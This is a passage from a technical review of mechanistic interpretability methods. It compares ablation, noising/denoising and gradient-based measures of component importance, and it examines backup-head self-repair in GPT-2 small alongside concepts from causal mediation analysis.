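Cross-interactions can also be positive. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating three name-copying heads of GPT-2 small together with eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so single-component scores miss almost half of the damage.

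Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both positive and negative cross-interactions in another circuit of GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work had described the first few MLPs as a chain in which most of them rely on those before. In a chain, ablating an early MLP removes the input of a later one, so ablating the later one as well does less further damage and the cross-interaction is negative. Four of the six pairs fitted this pattern. But ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. MLP 2 also had a positive cross-interaction with MLP 3. MLP 2 therefore partly compensates for the loss of either neighbour, and ranking MLPs by their individual effects would understate their joint effect.

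#### Two meanings of redundancy

Other papers give these signs different names. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from colliders. The effects of ablating two heads in its first layer separately sum to 2.244, but ablating them together has an effect of only 0.732. The paper calls the heads redundant because their effects overlap. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which ablates heads and MLP neurons in medical language models, also calls a joint effect below the sum redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues would call this a serial dependency and reserve redundancy for a joint effect above the sum, as in the OR gate.

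The sign alone does not show which description is right. The jet-tagger heads do not form a chain, because heads in the same layer cannot feed each other, but a later part of the model might depend on both. The shortfall could also arise because either ablation alone destroys most of the behaviour, leaving little for the other to remove.

The choice of name can lead to a wrong conclusion. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed sets of three internal features from a model trained on single-cell data. Of 5,000 measured joint effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only 0.14% were larger. The paper infers that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once. But a gate that needs all three (an AND gate) would also give a joint effect below the sum. If removing any one feature has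 an effect of 1, removing all three also has an effect of 1, while the separate effects sum to 3. The result is good evidence that effects are not additive outside language models, but it can't rule out AND gates.

### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the comparison of noising and denoising to label a circuit. They work with edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. Besides AND and OR gates, they define an ADDER gate, in which the receiving component sums its inputs. An ADDER input has the same effect whichever prompt the model runs on, so its NIE equals its PIE.

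They show that noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while denoising recovers all those of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. They therefore assign an edge to an AND gate if it appears only in the noising circuit, to an OR gate if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and to an ADDER gate if it appears in both. In effect, this rule sorts edges by whether their INT is positive, negative or close to zero.

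To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component in GPT-2 small and measured how much the predictions changed. Removing two edges changed them about as much as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one edge changed them little. This OR result partly follows from the method, since an edge is labeled OR when noising it has no visible effect, but the comparison between one and two edges is a separate test. The labels also agree with what researchers already knew about the circuit. OR gates mostly received edges from heads that do the same job, while AND gates received edges from heads that do different jobs.

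Using both interventions also made circuits more complete. On three tasks, removing a circuit found with noising and denoising damaged the model's performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found with noising alone. Searches with different random seeds also produced more similar circuits when they used both interventions, presumably because a search based on noising keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate and discards the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better than the old ones. This is to be expected, because a single edge from each OR gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour.

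The labels depend on a cut-off. If the noising circuit is larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and get the label AND. Chen and colleagues deal with this by giving the two circuits the same number of edges, but they assume this equality rather than measuring it in the model. Their claim that any circuit is a combination of the three gates also leaves out heads that suppress the right answer, because removing an input from any of the gates, as they define them, either weakens the result or leaves it unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda call such negative components an unsolved problem, since a circuit that omits them can seem to recover more than the full performance.

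A component can also belong to several gates. Suppose the output is ($M$ OR $B_1$) + ($M$ AND $B_2$). Component $M$ is redundant with $B_1$ and depends on $B_2$, but these two interactions cancel, so its NIE and PIE are both 1 and its INT is 0, the same values as for an input to an ADDER gate. Cross-interactions recover the two interactions, with $+1$ for $M$ and $B_1$ and $-1$ for $M$ and $B_2$.

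In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove that even scores for pairs can misrepresent how inputs interact. Their example has three binary inputs, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three inputs together determine the output, but knowing only one or two of them doesn't help predict it. Some standard interaction scores are zero for every pair, and others are plus or minus a quarter, although two inputs interact only in the presence of the third.

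As an alternative, Aghilar and colleagues measure how much a component improves the prediction when added to each possible set of other components. The smallest improvement is the component's unique contribution. Redundancy is the improvement it makes alone minus that minimum, and synergy is its largest improvement minus the one it makes alone. In the three-input example, all of the improvement is synergy. On the Mary and John task, the method distinguished redundant backup heads from pairs of heads that work together. But it had to examine all 1,024 combinations of ten heads, and each additional head doubles that number. Aghilar and colleagues also stress that their theorem concerns a minimal example and does not show that a single score must fail in every network.

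### Whether to remove the interaction or report it

If INT contaminates the usual score, the obvious response is to get rid of it. Each way of doing so loses something.

- Denoising excludes INT by definition, but it overlooks components that matter only when others are active. On the Mary and John task, nine heads help to locate the repeated name. All nine are among the top 26 by NIE, and only one is by PIE.
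- A corrupted prompt closer to the clean one reduces the distances in Proposition 3.2. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced names symmetrically instead of using three unrelated names, INT almost vanished and the two rankings nearly agreed. But the four induction heads then fell out of the top 26 by NIE, including one that had ranked second.
- Treating a group of components as a single unit absorbs the interactions inside the group. Those with the outside remain, as the cross-interaction of $-2.52$ between the circuit and the other heads shows.
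- Testing every combination would account for all the interactions, but no one can do that for a model of realistic size.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT alongside NIE and PIE, as some epidemiologists do with interactions between a treatment and a mediator. A large INT indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt and that ranking components one at a time may miss important ones. Measuring INT requires only one denoising run per component beyond the noising run that researchers already make.

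Reporting INT requires an actual corrupted prompt. Mean ablation inserts a value that no single input produces, so it leaves PIE and INT undefined. Most of the earlier evidence on backup heads therefore can't be converted to these measures. INT is also easier to interpret in a model whose parts have distinct jobs. Researchers had established that the parts of the Mary and John circuit do by removing groups of heads, before anyone measured INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when a function is spread across many components, the interactions mix many relationships and may have no clear meaning.

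The claim that a single component has no importance of its own is therefore too strong as a general rule. On subject-verb agreement, a component's importance hardly depends on the state of the rest of the model, so a single score is good enough. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium, a head has no definite importance until the researcher specifies whether the other components hold their clean or corrupted values.

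## Assumptions behind the measures, and errors the intervention can cause

A researcher has to specify more than the state of the other components before a mediation measure has a definite value. In research on people, the measure is clearly defined, but the main difficulty is that no experiment can produce its value, so researchers have to rely on assumptions they cannot check against the data.

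### What studies of people must assume

Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, list the conditions under which data on people determine direct and indirect effects. The most familiar condition is that no confounders go unmeasured. Suppose that, in the anti-smoking trial described earlier, a salty diet raises blood pressure and also damages the heart in some other way. People with high blood pressure will then have more heart attacks partly because of what they eat, and a researcher who did not record diet will overestimate the effect of blood pressure. Randomising who joins the programme doesn't solve this, because blood pressure still varies with diet within each group.

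Cross-world independence is harder to picture. Write $V$ for the background facts that the researcher recorded. The assumption is

$$Y(1, m) \perp M(0) \mid V .$$

Among people with the same background, the outcome a person would have if treated and held at blood pressure $m$ must be unrelated to the blood pressure that person would have had without treatment. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, note that nobody can observe the mixed outcome $Y(1, M(0))$ even in principle, because no one is both treated and untreated at once. Such assumptions deter many researchers. Of 161 political science articles from 2022 and 2023 that tested a causal mechanism, only 16 used formal mediation analysis.

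Computing an effect in a network does not require assuming cross-world independence or the absence of hidden common causes. An ablation cuts the component off from everything that normally determines its value, so no hidden common cause can influence both the component and the output. Cross-world independence is needed only when researchers cannot measure the outcome under one condition with the mediator held at its value from another, and patching lets them measure this in a network. The result is exact for a single prompt, whereas a trial gives only group averages.

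Two of Zhou and Wodtke's other conditions, positivity and consistency, apply differently to networks. Positivity requires every mediator value to have some chance of occurring under each treatment, because otherwise the data contain no such cases. In a network, a researcher can impose a combination of treatment and mediator value that no prompt produces and still get a result, but that result describes a state the model never enters on its own. Consistency requires all versions of a treatment or mediator value to have the same effect. A head can be removed in at least three ways, by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value from another prompt, and these can change the model's output by different amounts.

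### The recanting witness

Researchers studying people must also assume that the treatment does not affect some third variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Quitting smoking can lead to weight gain, and weight affects both blood pressure and the heart. Zhou and Wodtke note that researchers then cannot determine the natural effects through blood pressure from the data, even if they record everyone's weight. The definition of these effects requires a person to have two weights at once, with the weight they would have had without the programme influencing their blood pressure and the weight they have with it affecting their heart.

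Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace the general problem to Avin and colleagues (2005). A recanting witness is a variable that lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator. The name compares it to a witness who testifies on one path that the treatment took place and denies it on the other. Every component in a transformer has such a witness, because the residual stream that enters a layer both feeds the layer's heads and continues past them.

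In studies of people, the recanting witness blocks identification, meaning that no ordinary experiment reveals the effect along the path. In a network, a researcher can measure this effect by supplying two versions of the stream in one run. In denoising, for example, the researcher gives the head the value it computed from the clean stream, while everything that bypasses the head carries corrupted values. The effect along the path is then the difference between the results of two runs.

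The researcher must still choose which path effect to compute and decide what to conclude from it. In the AND gate described earlier, the effect along the component's path is 1 if the bypass is clean and 0 if the bypass is corrupted. Both values are exact, but a researcher who measured the effect only with the bypass corrupted would report a failed pathway.

The number of paths adds to the difficulty. With one treatment, one outcome and two mediators in sequence, Zhou and Wodtke count four paths, but they split the total effect into only three parts because two of the paths go through the first mediator. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a signal can pass through any one of 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives $13^{12}$ (about 23 trillion) routes, not counting the MLPs. Researchers therefore have to group paths, and a group's effect can be zero because the effects of its paths cancel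 out.

### Averaging over prompts

Effects can also cancel across prompts. If a component raises the right answer's logit by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is 0, even though its pathway works on every prompt and there is no compensation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention a similar medical case, in which alcohol made infection with the bacterium *H. pylori* more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones.

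An average can also make a broken path look intact. Researchers commonly take a treatment's average effect on a mediator as evidence that the treatment works through it. Blackwell and colleagues prove that, if only the treatment is randomised, such evidence can neither establish nor rule out an indirect effect, partly because the people whose mediator shifted may not be those for whom the mediator matters. In a network, suppose removing a head changes a later neuron on half the prompts, and this neuron affects the answer only on the other half. Both links look sound on average, but no prompt has a working path from the head to the answer. If removing the head leaves the answer unchanged, a researcher who saw only the averages might infer that the network had compensated, when the pathway had failed on every prompt.

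Blackwell and colleagues show that, in studies of people, a zero average effect on the mediator rules the mechanism out if we also assume that the treatment can move everyone's mediator in only one direction. In a network, the researcher can instead inspect the effect on each prompt. Averaging absolute values is an easier safeguard, but it also stops random variation from cancelling out, so even an unimportant component may get a sizeable score.

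### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ran the largest early study of these problems in practice, removing single heads on ordinary text. They tested three Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, using a million tokens of text for most models and fewer for the largest.

The study replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined repair as the total effect on the correct next word's logit minus the direct effect. It averaged repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, because most heads matter on only a few tokens. It also shifted the logits to have a mean of zero, so that an equal change in all of them would not count as repair.

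The repair varied too much between tokens to fit a simple rule such as "later components restore 70%". When Rushing and Nanda removed one head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M that had large direct effects, the size of its direct effect on a token barely predicted how far the logit moved. They concluded that repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

They split the repair into three parts: changes in later heads, changes in later MLPs, and a remainder that they assigned to the final normalisation. The interpretation of the MLP part depends on whether one examines whole layers or single neurons. They removed a head from layer 10 of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens on which the last MLP layer offset the removal most. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the right word's logit even in the intact model, so its repair looks something like a takeover, in which it raises the logit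 further. But the single neuron that offset the most on each token had usually been lowering that logit, and it lowered it less after the removal, so at the level of neurons the repair looks like reduced suppression.

A few such neurons accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where a layer has 11,008 neurons, the top neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. The neurons differed between prompts, though. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. These figures are also somewhat biased towards the anti-erasure account, because Rushing and Nanda picked the neurons after seeing how much each had changed. About 40% of the neurons in the layer changed a little, and their changes largely cancelled out, so the contributions of the top few can add up to more than the layer's total repair.

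### How much of the repair is normalisation

Rushing and Nanda had expected heads and MLPs to account for nearly all the repair. The surprise was the normalisation step. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head with nothing but the normalisation after it,

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta \mathrm{DE} .$$

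The first term is the repair. In the earlier example, where the logit is 10 and the head adds 0.5, the ratio $S/S'$ was about 1.02. If the ratio were 1.06, the first term would be 0.6 and the second $-0.53$, so removing the head would raise the right word's logit by 0.07, even though the head had supported that word. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they set a last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero.

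Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's share at about 30%. They divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect on each token, cut off values below 0 and above 100%, and averaged. The figure is therefore a share of the direct effect, although they also describe it as a share of the repair. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit, later changes restore 0.6, and normalisation supplies 0.3 of that, its share is 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the repair. The cut-off also affects the average. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation offsets 30% of the loss on every token, or all of the loss on 30% of tokens and none on the others. Rushing and Nanda say the number shows only that the effect exists and is not small.

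Two results from 2026 suggest that normalisation plays a much smaller role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze normalisation in GPT-2 small by recording the divisor at every normalisation step and reusing the recorded values after removing the three name-copying heads. The documented backups kept 81% of the growth in their ablation effects. Because the score squares changes in the logits, the growth of a backup that did almost nothing before the removal would drop to 81% if its effect on the logits shrank by only about 10%. Other heads lost more in comparison, with their average growth falling from roughly zero to below zero, so the backups stood out more clearly with normalisation frozen.

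Ahmad and colleagues calculated how much of the later neurons' responses the final divisor could explain. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't change the contribution's sign. When they replaced the core neurons' values with those from the partner prompt, one neuron in Gemma went from $-1.42$ to $+0.47$ on true statements, and rescaling could account for 0.2% of that change. The largest share they found was 4.5%, at a dose of $-7$, far outside the natural range. Within the natural range, the largest share was 0.6%.

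The three figures measure different things.

| What the researchers changed | Normalisation tested | Quantity the figure refers to | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head at a time, on ordinary text | Final step | The head's direct effect | About 30% due to normalisation |
| Three name-copying heads, set to zero | Every step | Growth in the backups' ablation effects | 81% left after freezing |
| One or two core neurons, moved to their partner's value or beyond | Final step | Change in a later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% due to normalisation |

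The choice of intervention explains much of the contrast. A deletion usually shrinks the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues' swap replaces one vector with another, which is longer than the original at high doses. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew as the dose increased, which made the later neurons' contributions look smaller than they would have with a frozen divisor. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletions, where they would keep a frozen divisor as a control. Their audit covered only 50 pairs of statements in each of three models.

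The share of repair due to normalisation also depends on a head's depth, so no single figure can describe a whole network. For the last-layer heads of Pythia-160M, normalisation accounts for all of the repair. The 2026 results make it unlikely that normalisation produced the backups in GPT-2 small or the counterweights in the verdict task, but neither result repeats the 2024 measurement, and "about 30%" remains a rough estimate for single heads on ordinary text.

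Researchers should let the divisor change if they want to know what the damaged model will output, and freeze it if they want to know whether another component responded. If the divisor changes, a small drop may look like compensation by a later component even when no later component responded.

### Where each ablation lands

Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation for the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. On the dose scale, $+1$ leaves a neuron at its natural value $a$, and $-1$ gives it the value $a'$ from the matched prompt. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then gives it the dose

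$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The neuron in the earlier invented example has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. If its average over a large set of prompts is 2.4, each common ablation delivers the dose shown in the table.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's value | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |
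| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Average | 2.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Another prompt, one draw | 2.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Another prompt, a second draw | 0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

On the true statement, zero ablation changes the neuron's activation by 3 and mean ablation changes it by 0.6. A later component that responded in proportion would change five times as much under zero ablation, so a researcher might conclude that it compensates strongly in one study and weakly in another. The problem is worse on the false statement, where the neuron's activation is already low and setting it to zero doubles the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove.

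The measured doses vary as much as this example suggests. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but in individual pairs the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. Replacing the value with one from another prompt of the same task is about equally likely to change almost nothing or to deliver a full swap, depending on whether the other statement is of the same kind or the opposite kind. The variance of that dose would be at least 1, and Ahmad and colleagues measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48.

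However, a large dose is not always a large disturbance. Suppose a pair has activations of 2.1 and 1.9. Setting the neuron to its average of 2.4 gives the true statement a dose of $+4$, although the neuron moved by only 0.3, to an ordinary value. The scale measures how much of one pair's contrast the ablation added or removed, so when that contrast is small, the dose indicates little about how unusual the new value is.

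The scale also requires a matched prompt. Ordinary text has none, so we would have to choose a contrast before we could determine the doses Rushing and Nanda applied to the heads. Ahmad and colleagues derive from their linear law that random replacements of different strengths plausibly explain some of the noise in Rushing and Nanda's results, but they did not test this on that data.

The replacement value seems to matter less for finding backups than for measuring how much they do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its search in GPT-2 small with zeros, averages, values from other prompts, and random values with a matching mean and spread. In all four cases, a known backup had a 94% to 97% chance of ranking above another head. Ranking heads by single ablations gave 60% to 75%.

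### Activations outside the natural range

Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can create a set of activations that no input could produce. The model never encountered such a state in training, so its response may be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. They came to suspect that many cases of repair might be side effects of such states, as the normalisation effect turned out to be. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite Grant and colleagues (2026) among those who attribute some patching failures to how researchers construct the intervention.

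Setting an activation to an extreme value may switch on a later component that never acts on real prompts, which would look like compensation. It may instead push later neurons into a range where they no longer respond, which would look like a failed pathway.

A replacement activation taken from a real prompt is natural on its own, but its combination with the model's other activations may not be. After patching, one head may carry "John" while every other part of the model carries "Mary". Patching only some directions inside a component can cause the same problem. Rushing and Nanda recommend patching single paths where possible and avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the length of the residual stream most. Researchers can also use small changes to test whether later components respond only to extreme activations. The backups in GPT-2 small already respond when the removed signal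 loses a quarter of its strength, so an extreme activation is not needed to explain their response.

### When gradients cancel

Measuring an ablation takes at least one run of the model per component, so many searches estimate the effects instead. One backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every component, and the estimated effect of moving a component from $a$ to $a'$ is

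$$(a' - a)\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}.$$

The gradient sums the effects along every path from the component to the output, including paths through later components. When the direct and indirect effects are large, similar in size and opposite in sign, they nearly cancel, and a modest error in either can be larger than their sum.

Suppose $Y = 2Z + R(Z)$, where the later part $R$ equals $-2Z$ when $Z$ is at least 0.25 and stays at $-0.5$ when $Z$ is lower. At $Z = 1$, the two terms have slopes of $+2$ and $-2$, so the gradient is 0 and the estimated effect of removing the component is also 0. Removing it by setting $Z$ to 0 actually lowers the output from 0 to $-0.5$. A search based on the gradient would discard this component, even though it adds 2 directly to the output and removing it does some harm.

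AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this with a step called GradDrop. As *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes it, GradDrop runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through what that layer adds and leaving the route around the layer open. The score is the average size of the resulting estimates. If the example had 12 layers, the pass that blocks $R$ would leave only the direct slope of 2, and the other passes would give 0. Blocking the component's own layer always gives 0, so the total is divided by 11, for a score of about 0.18.

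That score estimates neither the total effect, which is $-0.5$, nor the direct effect, which is $-2$. It is useful because it isn't zero, so the search keeps the component. A component would also score 0.18 if a counterweight completely offset its loss. This is an error when predicting the result of an ablation, but an advantage when looking for compensated components. AtP\* separately corrects for saturated attention, where a small change in the attention scores has almost no effect but a large one would. Edin and colleagues (2025) also correct for self-repair in gradient estimates, by making the backward pass account for interactions.

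GradDrop does not help with a perfectly dormant backup, because the backup's gradient is zero even without cancellation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*'s test on GPT-2 small, a known backup ranked above another head 65% of the time with plain gradients and 66.5% with GradDrop. Computing the gradients again with the name-copying heads removed, then subtracting the intact model's scores, raised these figures to 91% and 94%.

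## Backup heads in GPT-2 small: testing for failure and compensation

Researchers have applied all of these measurements to the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, so we can compare the results to see how far they agree. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9. The last layer is layer 11. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so a head can respond only to the removal of a head in an earlier layer.

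### How group removal exposed the backups

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits, starting with the heads that affect them directly. They ran the model on a Mary and John prompt, replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and held all other heads at their intact values. They let the MLPs recompute, so the study's "direct" effects include paths through MLPs, which the direct-effect formula given earlier excludes.

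Patching L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These are the name-copying heads of the earlier sections, which Wang and colleagues call name movers. On average they direct 59% of their attention to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For these heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised the logit difference. These two heads, the negative name movers, lower the logits of the names they attend to. They are the suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues later studied.

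Most roles in the circuit are shared by several heads, so Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching in the ablated model, the main contributors to "Mary" were heads that had contributed little before. The negative name movers also worked against "Mary" less, and one of them, L10H7, now raised the logit difference.

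They then picked eight heads that had no other known role in the circuit and whose effect after the removal exceeded 2%, and named them backup name movers. They call this choice arbitrary. In the intact model, L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, while L9H7 attends to the second "John" and suppresses that name. The 2% threshold applies to a head's effect after the removal, so a head could pass it without having changed.

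The usual check on a circuit, whether it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself, would not have revealed the backups. A smaller circuit without backups or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, whereas the full circuit of 26 heads came only within 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to still match after the same heads are removed from both. The smaller circuit failed this test when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. The full circuit passed those trials, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09. The eight backups are therefore not a complete list of the components that can compensate.

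### Total against direct effect

The simplest test compares the name movers' direct contribution to the logit difference with how much the logit difference falls when they are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* set the three name movers to zero on 96 prompts, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The summed direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

These figures also show roughly how much the name movers had contributed. With the normalisation divisor held fixed, the total change of $-0.28$ equals the name movers' direct effect plus the changes in all other contributions. The backups account for $+1.11$ of those changes, so the name movers must have contributed about 1.4, plus whatever the rest of the model restored.

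If the pathway had failed, the name movers would have had no direct effect, and later heads would have had no lost signal to respond to. The result rules out such a failure between the name movers and the logits. It does not show that the backup heads' response preserved the answer, because the negative name movers and the MLPs may also have changed.

### Freezing the backups

Freezing the backup heads tests whether their response to the ablation mattered. If the pathway had failed without compensation, freezing them would cause no further loss. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. (The backups' initial contribution was, coincidentally, also 0.57.)

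The backups' direct contribution had grown by 1.11, but freezing them caused a loss of only 0.57, so other parts of the model probably offset some of the freezing too. For instance, if the backups write less towards "Mary", L11H10 has less to suppress. Freezing a group therefore measures what its response adds after later components have adjusted, which can be less than the response itself.

Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a spread of ±0.37. The order of the layers may explain this large spread. Of the 141 heads that remain after removing the name movers, 118 are in layers 0 to 9 and cannot respond to the removal, so a random set of eight contains on average only about one head that can. Drawing the random heads from layers 10 and 11 would give a fairer comparison. L9H0 and L9H7 cannot respond either, so freezing them has no effect, and the loss of 0.57 comes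 entirely from the other six backups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment with sets of eight heads chosen by other rules.

| How the eight heads were chosen | Further loss when frozen |
|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 |
| Growth in ablation effect after the removal (the co-ablation score) | 0.90 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the logit difference | 1.62 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' in the intact model | 1.97 |
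| Size of ablation effect after the removal, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.27 |

Freezing the heads with the largest effects after the removal caused almost no loss. The damaged model depends on these heads, but they were not compensating for the damage. Choosing heads by growth in direct contribution gave a loss of 1.62, and this set regularly included L10H7, a negative name mover. Freezing L10H7 at its intact output keeps it suppressing "Mary" even though the name movers no longer promote that name. The paper treats 1.62 as an overshoot because it aims to find the backup heads. But if the question is whether the model compensated at all, weaker suppression by a negative name mover counts as much as extra copying by a backup head.

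### Removing both groups

Removing the backups along with the name movers can also show that the backups matter. If the output did not depend on the name movers, removing both groups would do no more damage than removing the backups alone.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. This is weaker evidence of compensation between the groups than it appears, because the sum seems to run over single heads. If so, some of the excess may come from compensation within a group, among the name movers or among the backups. A more specific test would compare the damage from removing both groups with the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

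### Noising and denoising

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of noising (NIE) and denoising (PIE) each head in the circuit, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. If a head's pathway had failed, both effects would be zero. The table shows the results for the three name movers and three of the heads that supply them with information.

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
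| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 | +0.378 | −0.443 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |

L9H9 has the highest PIE of all 144 heads, so its signal can clearly reach the output, but in the clean run the rest of the model nearly makes up for its loss. Noising alone would be even more misleading for L9H6. Corrupting this head, which is a name mover, raises the logit difference by 0.473, which ranks it 142nd of the 144 heads and makes it look harmful.

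Relying on denoising alone would lead to the opposite mistake, treating L3H0 as a failed pathway. Its PIE is zero because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for the later heads to act on. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, each head mattered less after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the other, as expected when one head depends on another. The strongest case was L8H6 with L5H5, whose joint effect was 0.503 less than the sum of their separate effects.

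A nonzero score in either direction therefore rules out a failed pathway, but zeros in both directions do not prove that the pathway failed, because a proportional counterweight also produces them. The scores are also averages across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts was larger than its mean, so a head that supports the answer on average may have little effect, or even the opposite effect, on a particular prompt.

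### Partial doses

The last test changes the upstream signal in steps, to see whether later heads respond gradually or switch on. If no signal reached a later head, its contribution would stay the same at every step. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach changed linearly with the upstream signal. All seven slopes were negative, meaning that as the signal weakened, each head contributed more towards the right name or less against it.

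The other three heads may not respond to the signal, or may respond too weakly or irregularly to fit the law. The seven may include gradual backups as well as suppressing heads, since both have negative slopes. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the documented backups also responded more as the researchers removed more of the three name movers, while the responses of matched random heads stayed flat.

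### What each test permits

| Test | Expected if the pathway had failed | Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total against direct effect | No direct effect, and no change in later contributions | Logit difference 2.57 → 2.29; backups' contribution 0.57 → 1.68 | The name movers wrote to the output, and other components offset most of their loss |
| Freezing | No further loss | 0.57 for the documented backups, 0.90 for the co-ablation set, 0.27 ± 0.37 for random heads | The response of these heads supported the answer, by takeover or by reduced opposition |
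| Removing both groups | The same damage as removing the backups alone | 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects | Single-head effects understate the group; how much is due to backup between the groups is unclear |
| Noising and denoising | Zero in both directions | L9H9: PIE +2.575, NIE +0.294 | L9H9's signal can reach the output, but the intact model hardly depends on it |
| Partial doses | A flat line for every later head | Seven of ten heads on a line, all with negative slopes | Later heads respond gradually, whether as opponents or as gradual backups |

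The order suits heads that write at the last position, where the direct effect is easy to calculate and can immediately rule out a failed pathway. For heads that act at earlier positions, such as L3H0, noising and denoising should come first because these heads have no direct effect on the answer.

Only the freezing test shows that a particular group's response preserved the answer. The direct-effect test shows that compensation occurred and how large the backups' response was, but other responses can offset most of even a large response.

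### Finding the backups without a list

Most of these tests require a researcher to know which heads to examine, but for most behaviours nobody has a list. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested whether its score could find the eight documented backups. The score's AUC, the chance that it ranks a backup above a non-backup head, was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model and 0.5 for guessing.

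All eight backups are in the last three layers, which makes a high AUC easier to achieve. A ranking that put every head in those layers first, in random order, would score about 0.91. Stronger evidence comes from removing heads other than the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, in how much removing them hurt task performance, and in how far it shifted the model's output. Using these sets in place of the name movers lowered the AUC to about 0.40. The score therefore depends on which heads are removed, and neither depth nor the amount of damage can explain why it is high.

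The top of the ranking is less accurate than the AUC suggests. Four of the eight backups are among the first eight heads, and six are among the first twenty. Rankings based on quite different information also score nearly as well. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93 and doesn't require removing anything. Ranking them by growth in direct contribution gives 0.971, but Wang and colleagues found the backups in a similar way, so this is hardly an independent check.

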